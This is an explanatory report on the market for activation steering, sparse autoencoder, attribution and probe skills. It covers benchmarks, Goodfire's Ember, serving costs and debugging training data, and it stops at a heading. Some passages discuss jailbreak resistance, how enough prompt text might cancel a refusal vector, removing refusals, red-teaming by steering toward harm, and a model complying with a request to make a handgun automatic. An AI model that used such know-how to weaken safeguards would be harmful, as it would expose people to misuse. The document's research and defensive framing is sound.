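# Commercial demand for activation steering and sparse autoencoder skills

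## The skills, and what counts as demand for them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists of a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before. For each token, every layer computes an activation, a list of usually thousands of numbers. Unlike the model's weights, which are parameters fixed by training, activations change with each new text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, have developed methods for reading and altering activations. Some companies now sell work based on these methods, and the large AI laboratories hire people who know them.

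Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and probes share the working assumption that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. If each token's activation were only three numbers, it would be a point in a room, and politeness might be the direction from one corner towards another.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards or away from some behaviour. The common recipe, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) sets out, is a difference of means. Run the model on a set of texts that show the behaviour and on a set that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

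v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

To steer, add a multiple of v to each new activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose a model has three activation numbers per token. Two polite texts give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 1, 1). Two rude texts give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 4), which average to (1, 2, 3). Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives v = (2, −1, −2). A new text produces (1, 2, 2), which is close to the rude average. Adding αv with α = 0.5 gives (2, 1.5, 1), which is closer to the polite average. The later layers compute the next token from these altered activations, with the model's weights unchanged, so polite wordings become more likely if v represents politeness.

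With α = 5 the same text would give (11, −3, −8), which is unlike anything either set of texts produced. Real models work poorly when steered this strongly. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that large multipliers degraded the text, so they limited the range.

A steering vector requires a modest amount of data. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of prompts that repeat one multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter, and averaged the difference in activations over many pairs. Making a vector took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, because the model only has to run forwards. The engineer needs to be able to read and change activations at the chosen layer.

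### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector starts from a concept that somebody has already picked. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone and looks for a vocabulary in which to describe them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list f, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = φ(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Df + c

W, b, D and c are numbers that the SAE learns, and φ sets weak entries to zero. Training minimises

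‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the error in rebuilding x and ‖f‖₀ counts the entries of f that are not zero. A larger λ buys a shorter description at the price of a less accurate one. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and when it tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, practitioners call it a feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models (open-weight meaning that anyone can download the parameters). These have between about 16,000 and 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active on a given token.

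An engineer can steer with a single feature in two ways. The first is to add the feature's direction dᵢ to the activation, exactly as with a steering vector. The second, used in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is to set the feature's entry in f to a chosen value, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever part of the original activation the SAE failed to reproduce.

Training an SAE takes large amounts of activation data, though the data needs no labels. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters across the suite. Few buyers would pay for training at that scale. Most practitioners download a finished SAE, so they can only work with models for which someone has already trained one.

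### Feature attribution

An SAE shows which features were active when a model produced some output. Feature attribution estimates how much each of them contributed. The direct way would be to reset one feature at a time to its average value, run the model again and see whether the output became less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work at OpenAI with an SAE of 2 million features, far too many for that, so they use a first-order approximation:

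δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss changes as the activation changes, and the loss is low when the model assigns the completion a high probability. For example, if g · dᵢ is −0.4 and the feature is 2 units above its average, then δᵢ is 0.8. This means that resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.8, so the feature probably helped produce the completion.

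The estimate fails where the gradient changes quickly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats high-scoring features as a shortlist to check by ablation (removing the feature) or patching (swapping in a value from another run). Attribution requires a trained SAE, activations and gradients, and examples of the behaviour paired with matching examples that lack it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 such pairs in one case and 148 in another.

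### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and reports whether some property is present. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest kind, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's activation and averages over the n tokens of the text:

s = (1/n) × (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ)

The system raises a flag if σ(s + b) exceeds a threshold τ, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that the scores match the labels on known examples.

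In the same three-number model, the probe uses the politeness direction w = (2, −1, −2) and b = 1.5. The new text (1, 2, 2) scores −2.5, which σ converts to about 0.08. The steered version scores 2, which σ converts to about 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the original as rude and the steered version as polite.

A probe needs labelled examples and read access to activations. Running it takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. Its weakness is the training set. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model may also have several directions for what people consider one concept, and the probe's makers may have sampled only some of them.

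All four techniques require access to the model's internals. Developers of closed models have this access, as do companies that run open-weight models. A company that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only text, so it cannot apply the techniques itself and depends on whatever controls the developer offers.

### What a practitioner can do that other engineers may not

A competent machine-learning engineer could implement the formulas above in a day. Specialists are better at capturing activations at scale, training and checking SAEs, labelling features, designing causal tests and measuring side effects.

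Capturing activations is harder on a live service than on a small research model. Companies run models on inference engines, software that gains speed partly by restricting access to the model's internals. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a free IBM plug-in that restores this access in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. They say the work began when David Cox asked, "Do your techniques work on vLLM?" Engineers often split models of more than 10 billion parameters across several processors, which adds a further difficulty, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes most earlier tools as incompatible with realistic use at that size. Storage and memory matter as well. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on long prompts cost over ten times as much for similar results.

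Checking an SAE takes judgement because, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, the field has no agreed measure of quality. They count active features, measure how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild, and insert the rebuilt activations into the model to see how much worse it predicts text. An SAE can do well on all three measures and still lack the feature a customer cares about.

Training produces features without labels. To label one, a practitioner looks for texts that activate it and similar texts that should not. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) call the similar texts hard negatives in *SAEScientist-Bench*. For example, an English text about Portuguese is a hard negative for a feature thought to represent the Portuguese language. Jørgensen and Hansen instead match features to the tags people had already given posts on Stack Exchange forums.

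A feature with a good label may not control anything, so causal testing is a separate skill. Tan and colleagues generate text from the untouched model, with the feature added, and with a random direction of the same size added, and they count only a gain over both controls. Even the expert-chosen reference features in their benchmark, which scored 98.9 out of 100 for telling the concept apart from other texts, scored 57.8 out of 100 for bringing it out in the model's writing. The two scores measure different things and are not directly comparable, but a practitioner who ran only the first test would overrate what the features can do.

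Side effects are what a product team is most likely to underestimate. Panickssery and colleagues checked their vectors against a standard test of general knowledge and found little damage. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) later steered three open-weight models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model rate the results on 67 behaviours, which took about 128,000 generated texts per model. Steering towards one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, against about 0.007 for random directions. Some effects ran in opposite directions. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. The similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the pattern of side effects,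 so comparing vectors beforehand cannot replace measuring the effects.

Such measurements also show whether steering is worth buying. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, scoring each on how well it produced the target concept and how much it damaged fluency, ability and safety. No activation steering method produced more of the concept than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall. A prompt also needs no specialist or access to activations. Prompting is therefore the baseline for changing behaviour, meaning the simpler method that steering has to beat before anyone has a reason to pay for it.

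### Ranking the evidence for demand

Demand here means that somebody gives up money to have a task done in this way when other ways are available. The evidence for it varies a good deal in quality. From strong to weak:

1. Repeat paid use in production. A customer who runs the method in a live product and pays for it again has seen the results and had time to try something cheaper.
2. Signed contracts and posted prices. A contract commits money, though a first contract may buy only a pilot. A posted price with no known buyers shows what the seller hopes for.
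3. Wages for named roles. An employer who pays an interpretability engineer is certainly paying, but for a bundle of abilities. Anthropic's advertisement for such a post asks for experiments on large models, reliable large-scale workflows and tool-building, and much of that is general engineering.
4. Venture funding. Investors in a company such as Goodfire are betting on customers who may come later. Their money pays salaries in the meantime, so it can create jobs for some years before the bet is settled.
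5. Public demonstrations. Golden Gate Claude, the 2024 version of Anthropic's model that kept returning to the bridge, proved that feature steering worked and drew attention. It did not show that anyone would pay for it.

The order is a rule of thumb. For example, a laboratory that employs a dozen interpretability engineers for five years is better evidence of demand than a price list without customers. Free software such as IBM's plug-in is hard to place because its use shows that people want the technique, but not what they would pay for it.

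### Two distinctions that can change the answer

Demand for a technique can grow without increasing demand for people who know it. This is most likely with probes. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that they are a "really boring technique" that works. Ordinary engineers can pick up a technique like that. IBM's plug-in lets a developer apply a vector by filling in a configuration file, and Kramár and colleagues had an automated system search for better probe designs. Someone still has to find out which parts of the model to read or change, which Ko and colleagues' tool does not do. One of their sample files lists 41 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. But many developers can reuse a file that one specialist writes. Wide use of the technique might satisfy a funder, but a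 student choosing what to learn needs to know how many of these specialists employers will hire.

A laboratory may hire interpretability researchers for years to understand its models, without any product using what they find. In that case, counting jobs alone would overstate the market for the technique.

The other distinction is between sales to product teams and laboratories' spending on their own safety research. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This production use is strong evidence that the technique works, but no outside firm has sold anything. OpenAI's work on attribution likewise involved no outside sale, because its own staff examined its own models. Only a handful of employers spend money this way, and their spending depends on their safety policies and on what regulators ask of them. A laboratory may also keep funding a method after results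 that would end a commercial contract, because it may value a modest chance of catching a rare and serious failure. Product teams, which are far more numerous, will usually ask whether the method beats a prompt or some fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on cost and quality. Laboratory spending alone can be enough for someone who wants a research post, but it does not show that ordinary businesses will buy steering.

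## Changing how a product's model behaves

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and wants it to keep a warm tone, refuse to give legal advice and answer only in Polish. Most teams would start by writing these requirements into the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. If the model kept ignoring them, the team could fine-tune it, often with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The team could also use steering, which would probably need a separate vector or feature for each requirement.

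| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write instructions | Collect examples of good answers | Collect contrasting texts, or find a feature in a trained SAE |
| Adjustment | Reword and try again | Change the examples and retrain | Search over layers, tokens and strengths |
| Serving | Extra tokens in each request | Changed weights, or an added LoRA module | A change inside the inference engine |
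| Moving to a new model | Reuse the prompt and retest | Train again | Build the vector again, or wait for a new SAE |

### Steering a model step by step

The engineer first chooses a layer, and no formula gives the right one. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026), a study of how to control a model's output language, found that language-specific features were most active in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Making a model answer in Polish might therefore require steering at a late layer, while changing its tone or refusals might not. Engineers usually build the vector at several layers and keep whichever gives the best answers to a set of test questions.

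The next step is to compute the steering vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared six recipes that differed only in the source of the activations. The tests covered three open-weight models and four kinds of behaviour: mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and talking nonsense. An answer counted as a success if it showed the behaviour and stayed readable. The most obvious recipe, averaging activations over finished answers that show the behaviour, such as warm replies for a warm tone, was the weakest and succeeded 20% of the time. Using the activations at the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model answers, succeeded 48% of the time. Their explanation is that the useful signal lies more in the state of a model about to do something than in the traces of having done it.

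Both figures come from the best layer and strength found in a search, so a vector built without that search would do worse. The better recipe also starts from a prompt that requests the behaviour, and a team that has such a prompt could send it to the model instead of steering.

The alternative is to look for a feature in an existing SAE. Wong and colleagues did this with only about 100 sentences in the target language. They kept the features that were active in every sentence, then discarded those that were also active on random strings of tokens, since these mostly responded to things like punctuation and spaces. This usually left fewer than five features per language. Across three models and twelve languages, steering with these features had the best average score of any steering method tested, on a measure that combined use of the right language with translation quality.

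That test withheld the name of the target language from the prompt to isolate the effect of steering. A product team would just write "answer in Polish" in the prompt. The method also works least well for English, which has few features of its own. Removing those features hardly affected the model's ability to predict English text, perhaps because English is mixed up with general concepts in these models.

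The engineer then sets the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for every feature and generated 20 answers at each, or 400 answers per feature. Testing many strengths matters because the usable range can be narrow. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gave a geometric reason in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Models seem to arrange some related concepts along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle. A straight push from Monday to Friday cuts through the middle of the circle, which corresponds to no day and produces activations the model has never had to process. According to Balsam, following the curve changes the behaviour without degrading the text. However, someone has to find the curve first, which is harder than subtracting two averages.

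Another way to limit the damage is to steer fewer tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, point out that many tokens already fit the desired behaviour, so steering them reduces fluency and gains little. Their method tracks how well the answer has matched the target so far and steers more often when the answer falls short. At the same share of steered tokens, it changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than the simpler selection rules they tried. Several of the researchers work at Vanguard, the investment company, so at least one large firm outside the AI industry has staff working on steering, though that is still some way from using it in a product.

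Before release, the team has to test for side effects. Ong and colleagues found that steering towards one behaviour shifted dozens of others, so a vector for warmth might also make the assistant promise refunds. Prompts and fine-tuning have side effects too, but a tester can read a prompt and guess from its wording where trouble might come from.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to reduce the work this testing takes. He measured 300 features in each of four small or medium-sized models, recording how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many other features it disturbed. He then predicted both from statistics available before any steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours. The predictions beat simple baselines, and choosing features by them helped on new texts, but the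 benefit varied by model. In GPT-2 small the chosen features were better on both measures, while in Llama 3.1 8B they disturbed fewer other features but were no more consistent. The most useful statistic also differed between models. The method could shorten a list of candidate features, but Duan steered one token at a time in short Wikipedia extracts, so the retailer could not use his method to predict whether its assistant will promise refunds.

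### From Golden Gate Claude to Ember and Kimi K2

Many people first saw steering in Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to a very high value and let the public talk to the model for a day. Its fixation on the bridge made it useless as a product, but it could still hold a conversation. In a follow-up that October, Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias. It found a moderate range of steering strengths in which general ability held up, but also some effects that one would not expect from the features' labels.

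Goodfire, founded in June 2024, tried to turn the technique into a service. Its *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* presented it as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". The company had noticed that customers preferred to change prompts and switch to newer models quickly rather than invest in fine-tuning. It argued that adjusting a feature was as easy as testing a new prompt, and advised fine-tuning only where a model needed new knowledge. But feature steering makes it harder to switch to a newer model than prompting does, because customers can usually reuse their prompts, while the features are specific to the old model and someone has to train an SAE for the new one.

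In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted interface for this kind of interpretability work. Ember ran two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a developer would find relevant features, edit them to create a variant of the model, see which features were active in some data, and save the variant. Developers could also describe the desired behaviour in a short prompt, and a function called Auto Steer would choose the features and their strengths. If they supplied a set of wanted example chats and a set of unwanted ones, Ember could rank the features that distinguished them.

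Ember's early users included the Japanese online retailer Rakuten and two AI testing organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, reports that Ember charged $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per minute for each organisation. Using the larger model continuously at that limit would have cost a customer about $137 a day, or $50,000 a year. On those terms, Ember suited experiments and small services, and it could not have earned much from any one customer.

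Ember is no longer on sale. Goodfire's Mark Bissell was still using it at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, to inspect and correct a Llama model's breach of confidentiality. AI Engineer, the event's organiser, notes that Goodfire deprecated the demonstration and the programming interface in February 2026. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, gave the likeliest reason that month in an interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She recalled that steering with the company's first interface "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", so the researchers started again. Balsam later said that a little steering in Ember did nothing and a lot produced gibberish, the same narrow range of useful strengths that engineers find elsewhere. Both remarks are about the technique, and Goodfire may also have had commercial reasons for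 withdrawing Ember. They still deserve some weight, because a company has little to gain by criticising its own former product. Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform for research on models.

Goodfire kept using steering. In the same interview, Bissell demonstrated it live on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on eight graphics processors. He asked Kimi to look for a bug in a large codebase and turned up feature 43205 while it was working. Within seconds the model was reasoning and answering in Gen Z slang, and it could still call its software tools. Goodfire had also found features for conciseness and for the choice of programming language, which customers are more likely to want.

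Most of the work behind the demonstration was engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the team collected activations for 3 billion tokens to train an SAE on a version of the model called Kimi K2 Thinking. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. A group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups could finish in six hours. A more naive approach would have needed nearly a week on the same hardware.

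Interviewer Vibhu Sapra asked what live steering would be used for in production, and Deng conceded that "it's not clear what the product is at the end of the day". She thought a quick way to turn a model into, say, an expert legal reasoner would clearly be valuable but would require much more sophisticated interventions than today's steering. The demonstration shows that scale is no longer a barrier for a well-equipped team, but not whether customers would buy a slang feature when they could write "use Gen Z slang" in a prompt.

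### How steering compares in tests

The test that did most to lower expectations was *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues. They asked two Gemma 2 models to follow ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, and used several methods to bring the concept out. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

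score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any one mark makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by filling an answer with references to a concept such as baseball if the answer no longer addresses the question. On average across the models and layers, prompting scored 0.89, LoRA 0.62, difference-of-means vectors 0.24 and SAE features 0.17. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, which should have given the SAEs an advantage.

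The task is somewhat artificial. The builders produced training examples by telling a language model to relate its answer to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Inserting an unrelated topic into answers is closer to Golden Gate Claude than to keeping a warm tone. Product teams would still face the same choice between methods, and the gap between those methods is large.

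Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that *AxBench* had underrated SAEs, and they retested them with three changes. They replaced the original labels, which came from a language model's descriptions of what activates each feature, with tags from Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches between a tag and a feature. They also dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and set the steering strength separately for each feature instead of using one setting for all. With these changes, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score on several forums but still scored below prompting.

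The labels seem to have made much of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the filter for influence on the output did little harm, and that the sparsity of the SAE hardly mattered. So a feature may steer well but look useless because its label is wrong, which is a reason to employ someone who can label features properly.

The comparison with LoRA is less solid because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts. Prompting also did better on the new tags, perhaps because the model understood simple labels such as "baseball" more easily, and LoRA might have improved too. The procedure starts from features that match some tag well, while a customer starts from a behaviour and may not find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage", see its main value in research, and do not recommend it for products. They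 also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair rival, since developers train these models to follow prompts, but a buyer gets that training at no extra cost.

Google DeepMind also found that prompting could match steering on its own model. In *Steering Gemini with BIDPO*, Alex Turner and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on pairs of better and worse answers. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by more than 10% and left most other abilities intact. After Google updated Gemini, the team's baseline prompts became much more effective and the vectors no longer beat them. The team ended the project. The researchers had full access to the model and plenty of computing power, so a lack of either doesn't explain the result. The result also suggests that steering's advantage over prompting may shrink over time,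 since each generation of models tends to follow instructions better. Yang and colleagues' later comparison, in which prompting also performed well against steering, fits that pattern.

Steering may be more useful for refusal, because users can try to get around a prompt by arguing with it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get past its safeguards), including those spread over several turns, but it did worse on general benchmarks, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

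When it launched Ember, Goodfire had claimed that it could make a model far more resistant to jailbreaks without affecting performance, latency or cost. The two results may be compatible. Goodfire's version raised the refusal feature only when it detected the pattern of a jailbreak, while the Microsoft team's steering also acted on harmless questions. If so, the harm to ordinary users depends mainly on how often the detector raises a false alarm. A team that tries this therefore needs a good detector as well as a good feature, and a buyer would want to know the false-alarm rate before anything else.

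Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) suggests applying steering at a different stage. Its automated pipeline starts from a written description of a trait, generates prompts that encourage or discourage that trait, and takes the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and a tendency to make things up, in two open-weight models. Ye and colleagues found averaging over answers to be a poor choice in their wider set of tasks. They note the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

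Subtracting a persona vector while the model was in use reduced the trait, but it could also lower scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. The model picked up less of the trait and kept more of its general ability. The idea is that if the training data push the model towards flattery, and the vector already supplies the flattery, training changes the weights less in that direction. Customers then receive an ordinary fine-tuned model that needs no steering while it runs.

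All such comparisons depend on how we define steering two models, or two features, equally hard. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using sentences in which the next word should be "is" or "are". They altered a fixed group of SAE features to make Llama 3.1 8B switch its answer, then checked whether a variant of the alteration had the same effect. The original alteration switched the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the two alterations had the same total size, the variant failed to switch 11 of those 175 and switched one that the original had not. When they instead scaled the variant to disturb the model's predictions as much as the original did, it matched the original on every input.

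Neither rule is right in general. On 24 sentences about gender, matching the size separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching by predictions also requires running the model on the inputs being tested, so it can be used as a diagnostic but not as a setting in a product. A buyer can learn little from a vendor's claim that one feature beats another "at equal strength" until the vendor explains how it measured strength.

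### What it costs to serve

Steering with an SAE should add little computation to running a large model. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has activations of 8,192 numbers, and the SAE has 65,536 features. The SAE's encoder, which turns activations into features, then has 65,536 × 8,192 weights, or about 537 million. Each weight needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, so the encoder needs about 1.07 billion operations per token. The model needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, so the encoder adds less than 1%. At two bytes per weight, the encoder takes up about 1 gigabyte of memory, compared with 140 for the model.

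Most steering does not even need the encoder. A vector is fixed in advance, so adding it takes some 16,000 operations per token. The same is nearly true of setting one feature to a chosen value. That method adds back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so everything cancels except the change in the one feature:

x′ = x + (a − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here a is the chosen value, fᵢ the feature's current value and dᵢ its direction. To find fᵢ, the engine needs only that feature's own row of the encoder, with 8,192 weights. (An exception is the type of SAE that keeps only the few largest features for each token, because it has to compute all of them to know which those are.)

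Access to the activations is harder, as Goodfire found when it modified SGLang, an open-source inference engine, for Kimi K2. The engine splits the model across eight processors, so each may hold only part of a result. It processes long prompts in separate pieces. It can also record a sequence of operations in advance and replay it, which makes it hard to insert a step that applies only sometimes. Goodfire avoided the problem with recorded sequences while collecting activations, because it only had to process existing text. Steering happens while the model is writing new text, when recorded sequences save the most time.

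Batching makes steering harder for a service with many customers. To keep its processors busy, an engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and processes them together. If one customer wants a warm tone and another wants a formal one, the engine has to track which tokens belong to each customer and add the right vector to them. Engines also save intermediate results for recurring prompts, such as a system prompt. Results saved under one steering setting may be wrong under another, unless the service steers only the tokens the model generates, as Ye and colleagues did.

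A company that runs its own copy of a model for one purpose can avoid nearly all of this. Adding the same vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to one layer's output, so engineers can build that constant into the model once. After that, steering needs no special access and doesn't affect batching. The retailer could easily serve a permanent warm tone this way, but different settings for each customer, settings that change during a conversation, and steering that depends on a detector require specialist engineering.

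Steering requires testing in every case. For each behaviour, the team has to find the right layer and strength and check for side effects, then do it all again for each new model. If a product uses two vectors, they may also interact. Prompt changes need retesting too, but a prompt that worked on the last model is usually a good starting point for the next.

### Why closed-model providers do not sell it

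OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three largest providers of closed models, do not appear to sell customers direct control over activations. Anthropic came closest in 2024, when it invited developers to apply for an experimental interface to some of Claude's features, but this did not become a general product. Customers can change a model's behavior through prompts, settings such as answer length or effort, and in some cases fine-tuning.

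Misuse is one possible explanation, because a customer who can make a model refuse more can usually make it refuse less. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* says that the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before it released Ember, and filtered inputs and outputs. Balsam regards removing refusal from a model of 8 billion parameters as harmless, but sees removing the safeguards from a very large agent as a different class of risk. Providers may also worry that a list of features and their effects would help competitors learn how a model works. Engineering is another possible explanation, because these companies serve enormous numbers of customers from shared machines.

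All of these probably play a part, but they seem too weak to explain the absence on their own. Providers have sold fine-tuning, even though it can also weaken refusals and requires serving different versions of a model to different customers. A provider could also offer a few harmless controls, such as warmth or brevity, without exposing anything sensitive. Ember is stronger evidence, because it closed even though Goodfire had solved the engineering and secrecy was no obstacle, since Llama's weights were already public. The simplest explanation is that most customers can get what they want from a prompt, and steering would be less reliable. If so, direct steering will stay rare until it can do something valuable that prompts cannot, even if the other obstacles disappear.

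### Where steering is still the better choice

The clearest example of a task that suits steering is preventing unwanted traits during fine-tuning, as with persona vectors. A prompt cannot easily do this, because the goal is to control how training changes the weights. The vector is removed before any customer uses the model.

Steering is also useful for red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to make a model produce harmful or unexpected output. Haize Labs used Ember for this. A tester can steer a model towards harmful behaviour directly, without first finding a prompt that produces it. Some loss of fluency hardly matters in this work, or in research that tests whether a feature causes a behaviour. Balsam values steering mainly as proof of causation, and called it "cheating" as a solution because it would be better for the model to behave correctly in the first place.

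Conditional refusal is promising but less certain. A vector does not take up space in the conversation, and a user cannot tell the model to ignore it. But Bissell described research by Goodfire's staff and others that treats steering and examples in a prompt as two ways of producing the same shift. By steering a model, the researchers could predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt would need to jailbreak it. If the two methods are interchangeable, a determined user could presumably cancel a steering vector with enough text, so conditional steering would make attacks harder but not rule them out.

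Steering could also give finer control over how strongly a model shows a trait. A writing tool might give users a slider for formality, which is hard to do with words like "slightly" and "very" in a prompt. The slider would need testing along its whole range, since doubling the steering strength may not double the formality. Steering may also be the natural choice for models that do not take instructions, such as models of proteins.

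The retailer therefore has little reason to start with steering. A prompt should be enough to make the assistant answer warmly and in Polish, and a simple check can catch the occasional answer in English. If customers kept persuading the assistant to give legal advice, the team could try fine-tuning or a separate filter, then compare both with conditional steering on real conversations.

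## Finding and fixing faults in a model and its training data

Steering suppresses a behaviour while a model runs but leaves the cause of the behaviour in place. A team that trains its own model can address the cause, which is often in the training data. Many faults enter during preference training, a late stage in which developers show the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. A preference dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, far more than anyone will read.

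### One job, from complaint to repair

Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the public preference data that the research institute Ai2 made for its Olmo models. Testers complain that the model now helps users make a handgun fully automatic if they say it is for a thriller. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes this fault in a real model.

The engineer first reproduces the fault by running several dozen such prompts, several times each because answers vary, through the versions of the model from before and after DPO. If only the later version complies, DPO probably introduced the fault. The test should also include harmless requests for thriller scenes, because a fix that made the model refuse all crime fiction would be no improvement.

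Next, the engineer looks for features that are active when the model complies and inactive when it refuses. The attribution formula that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used can rank these features by their likely contribution. Suppose the top feature seems to represent fictional framing. Its link to compliance is so far only a correlation, so the engineer turns the feature down and regenerates the answers. If refusals return, and an equally large change in a random direction does not restore them, the feature is probably part of the cause.

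The engineer then searches the training data for the pairs responsible. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's method, put related SAE features into groups and score each pair on each group:

u = (features active in the chosen response − features active in the rejected one) / (features in the group)

Suppose a group has four features related to refusal, of which one is active in the chosen response and three in the rejected one. Then u = (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, so training on this pair should make the model refuse less. They also sort the pairs into clusters with similar content and calculate

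Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u in the rest of the data)

If u averages −0.5 among crime stories and +0.1 elsewhere, Δ is −0.6. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer, which makes many features more active in them regardless of subject. Bhalla and colleagues keep only results with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

The engineer can now delete the offending pairs or leave them in and change the reward:

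r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Engineers can also steer the model towards the unwanted behaviour during training and stop afterwards, as with persona vectors. Inoculation prompting is similar, but uses a prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. This reduces the pressure on the model to learn the behaviour as a general habit, and the engineer removes the prompt after training.

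Finally, the engineer retrains the model and repeats the tests, adding new prompts and general benchmarks. This can be the slowest step. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which studied harmful compliance in an earlier Olmo model, examined only one behaviour in depth because checking each repair required a full DPO run.

Reproducing the fault and retesting are ordinary engineering. A customer would pay an interpretability specialist, or a tool, for the steps in between.

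### What Silico automates

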